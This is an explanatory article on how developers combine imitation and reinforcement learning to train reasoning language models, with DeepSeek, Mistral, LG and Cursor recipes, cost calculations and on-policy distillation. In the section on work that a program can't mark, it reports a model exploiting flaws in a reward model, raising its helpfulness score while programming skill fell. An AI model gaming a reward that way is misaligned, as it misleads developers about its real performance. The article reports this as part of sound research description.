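Guo and colleagues argue that progress depends less on large-scale human annotation than on "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". People still play a large part in supplying the questions and the verifier.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 80,000 reasoning questions with checkable answers: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek also lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems under programming that aren't included in this total. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and the bugs came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Computer programs generated some of the logic puzzles, but people had written most of the other questions for their own purposes.

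Programming contests don't publish all their test cases, so DeepSeek had to build its own for 7,655 problems from two contest sites. One of its models wrote programs that generated possible tests. To build the verifier, DeepSeek then used contestants' correct submissions to discard faulty tests, and their incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed mistakes.

A question with an answer can provide much more training than a worked trace, because a model can attempt it many times. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step. That made about 5.3 million attempts, none written by people, at roughly 4 cents each. But the low total cost also depended on the supply of old exams. Commissioning 80,000 new questions with carefully checked answers, at an assumed $50 each, would cost $4 million, about 20 times as much as R1-Zero's computing time. Reinforcement learning therefore removes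 the cost of writing traces but can leave a large bill for questions, especially in fields that have no archive of exams.

### What developers combine

Most published recipes use both imitation and reinforcement learning. The examples below come from DeepSeek's two reports on R1 and its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); the French company Mistral's *Magistral* (2025); and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes EXAONE 4.0, a model from the Korean company LG.

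| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and later stages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Nothing after pretraining | One long run |
| R1 | SFT on thousands of reworded R1-Zero traces | Reinforcement learning, SFT on 800,000 examples, more reinforcement learning |
| Magistral (side experiment) | SFT on 1.3 million traces from R1 | Reinforcement learning on the hardest problems |
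| EXAONE 4.0 | Joint training on reasoning and ordinary chat | Reinforcement learning, then preference training |
| Composer 2 | More pretraining on code, then a short round of SFT | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks carried out with tools |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Separate SFT for each specialist model | Reinforcement learning for each specialist, then distillation into one model |

Mistral's experiment is a useful test of DeepSeek's worry that imitation restricts later learning. After Mistral fine-tuned its Medium 3 model on R1's traces, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and by 5 points on a programming test. The final model did about as well as R1 in mathematics and programming. Medium 3 clearly still had room to improve after fine-tuning on more than a million examples. However, the traces came from a model rather than from people, and higher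 accuracy doesn't prove that the trained model found new strategies.

DeepSeek has gone back to starting with imitation. It first trains each V4 specialist, whether for mathematics, programming or following instructions, with SFT on "high-quality, domain-specific data", which it says is needed to establish basic abilities. It doesn't say there who wrote the examples. Cursor had a similar aim when it gave Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, more pretraining on code. In tests with a smaller Qwen model, Cursor found that this extra pretraining led to better results from reinforcement learning, much as mid-training did in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments.

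Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that reasoning examples for SFT now usually come from stronger models or automated pipelines. They also describe a conflict between training a model to copy its examples closely and leaving it able to explore during later reinforcement learning. Some developers try to preserve the probability of alternatives that the examples don't use. Others use SFT on problems where all the model's attempts fail and reinforcement learning on problems where some succeed.

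Another approach changes how much each token counts. Ordinary SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely. One method in Yu and colleagues' survey instead weights a token with loss ℓ in proportion to

$$e^{-\ell/\tau},$$

where τ is the median loss. If τ is 0.69, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 gets nearly 8,000 times the weight of one to which it gave 0.001. This protects the model from odd wording, but an unlikely token may also be the one clever step in a solution. Yu and colleagues note that methods based on probability or loss alone struggle to tell the two apart.

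### Correcting the student's own attempts

DeepSeek merges the V4 specialists with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model evaluates every token. At each point, training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)},$$

where π_S(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v as the next one.

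Suppose that, partway through an attempt, the student gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "subtract" 0.3 and "multiply" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log(3/7), or about 0.41, and training shifts the student towards "subtract". Another version needs less computation because it uses only the token the student generated. The difference is 1.10 after "add" and −0.85 after "subtract", so this estimate averages the same 0.41 but is much noisier. DeepSeek does the full calculation over the whole vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens may be especially valuable when one student has to learn from many specialists.

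This resembles DAgger, a 2010 method in which an expert labels the situations that the imitator reaches. It addresses two of the suspected weaknesses of human traces, because the student learns from its own text, whose style is familiar, and gets guidance after its mistakes as well as along the correct path. The teacher's probabilities also give feedback on every step, unlike a reward for the final answer.

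A person can't easily replace a teacher model, because nobody can state a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next words. People could still correct a student's unfinished attempts, but they would have to do so again as the student changed. A model can give feedback continuously, which is a practical advantage over people even if the people reason better.

### When each method makes sense

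The choice between paying people and sampling from a model depends partly on how often the model succeeds. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the probability that it is correct, and h the price of a human-written trace. A model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce a correct trace, so it is cheaper than a person when

$$\frac{c}{p}<h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{h}.$$

If a model's attempt costs one cent and a human-written trace costs $100, using the model costs no more on average even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. At those prices, it is worth paying people only for problems the model almost never solves or cannot solve.

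This calculation assumes that checking is free. If someone has to read every attempt, at a cost of v each, the condition becomes p > (c + v)/h. If v is $5, the model has to succeed about once in 20 attempts. When checking an answer costs as much as writing one, the model has no price advantage. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the benefit of reinforcement learning similarly disappeared when judging was as hard as writing.

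The verifier also has to be more reliable when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. If half the attempts are correct, 99% of those it accepts are correct. If one in 1,000 is correct, only 9% of the accepted attempts are, and training would mostly reward mistakes. DeepSeek's science questions have a milder version of this problem, because each offers four to eight options and a model that guesses will be right 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't reliably check them. Software can reliably check the proofs that a model can write in a proof language such as Lean.

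A developer with a good verifier and a base model that sometimes solves the problems can start reinforcement learning straight away, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. If the base model almost never solves them, it first needs easier problems, hints, more pretraining or some examples. DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed because they lacked this preparation.

Access to a stronger teacher also affects the choice of method, because imitation can then supply successes that the student would rarely find. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of a teacher's traces could beat reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model. The distilled model was more inclined to try several approaches and to reflect on its progress. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning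 for the strongest models and distillation for smaller ones. DeepSeek-V4 is a partial exception, because DeepSeek first trains specialist models as its own teachers and then combines them.

Developers also use examples to make a model's output readable. When DeepSeek prepared R1's large fine-tuning set, it removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, even if the answer was correct. For general questions, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening about what the user needs. LG instead used preference training to make EXAONE's answers correct, brief and consistent in language. A developer that cares only about the final answer could skip both methods, but most developers sell their models to people who read the output.

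### Work that a program can't mark

An essay prompt has no single correct answer, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to predict which of two responses is more helpful. DeepSeek-V3 produced the 66,000 comparisons used to train it, judging each pair four times. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a sign that the model being trained was exploiting flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning.

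*DeepSeek-R1* states that, for tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Demonstrations are safer for these tasks because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match fixed examples, so the model can't raise a score by writing something worse. Matching the examples may cap the model near their level, but it also keeps the model from drifting far below them. This may be a good trade-off if people wrote the examples well.

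Data labeled "human annotation" can include text written by a model. R1's fine-tuning set included 177,812 general examples, covering tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used for V3, and for some tasks it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer. Annotators then checked the results. DeepSeek found that the added reasoning helped the model understand what users wanted, including the format of the answer. It doesn't say how many of the examples people wrote from scratch.

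The range of work that a program can grade also changes over time. In 2025 DeepSeek could check software engineering work automatically by running tests, but the tests took so long that it made little use of reinforcement learning there. By March 2026, Cursor had made reinforcement learning on such work a main stage of Composer 2's training. Writing is harder to grade by program, because faster computers don't settle what makes one essay better than another. A developer can hire people to write good essays, compare essays or draw up a grading guide, but all three depend on those people's judgement.
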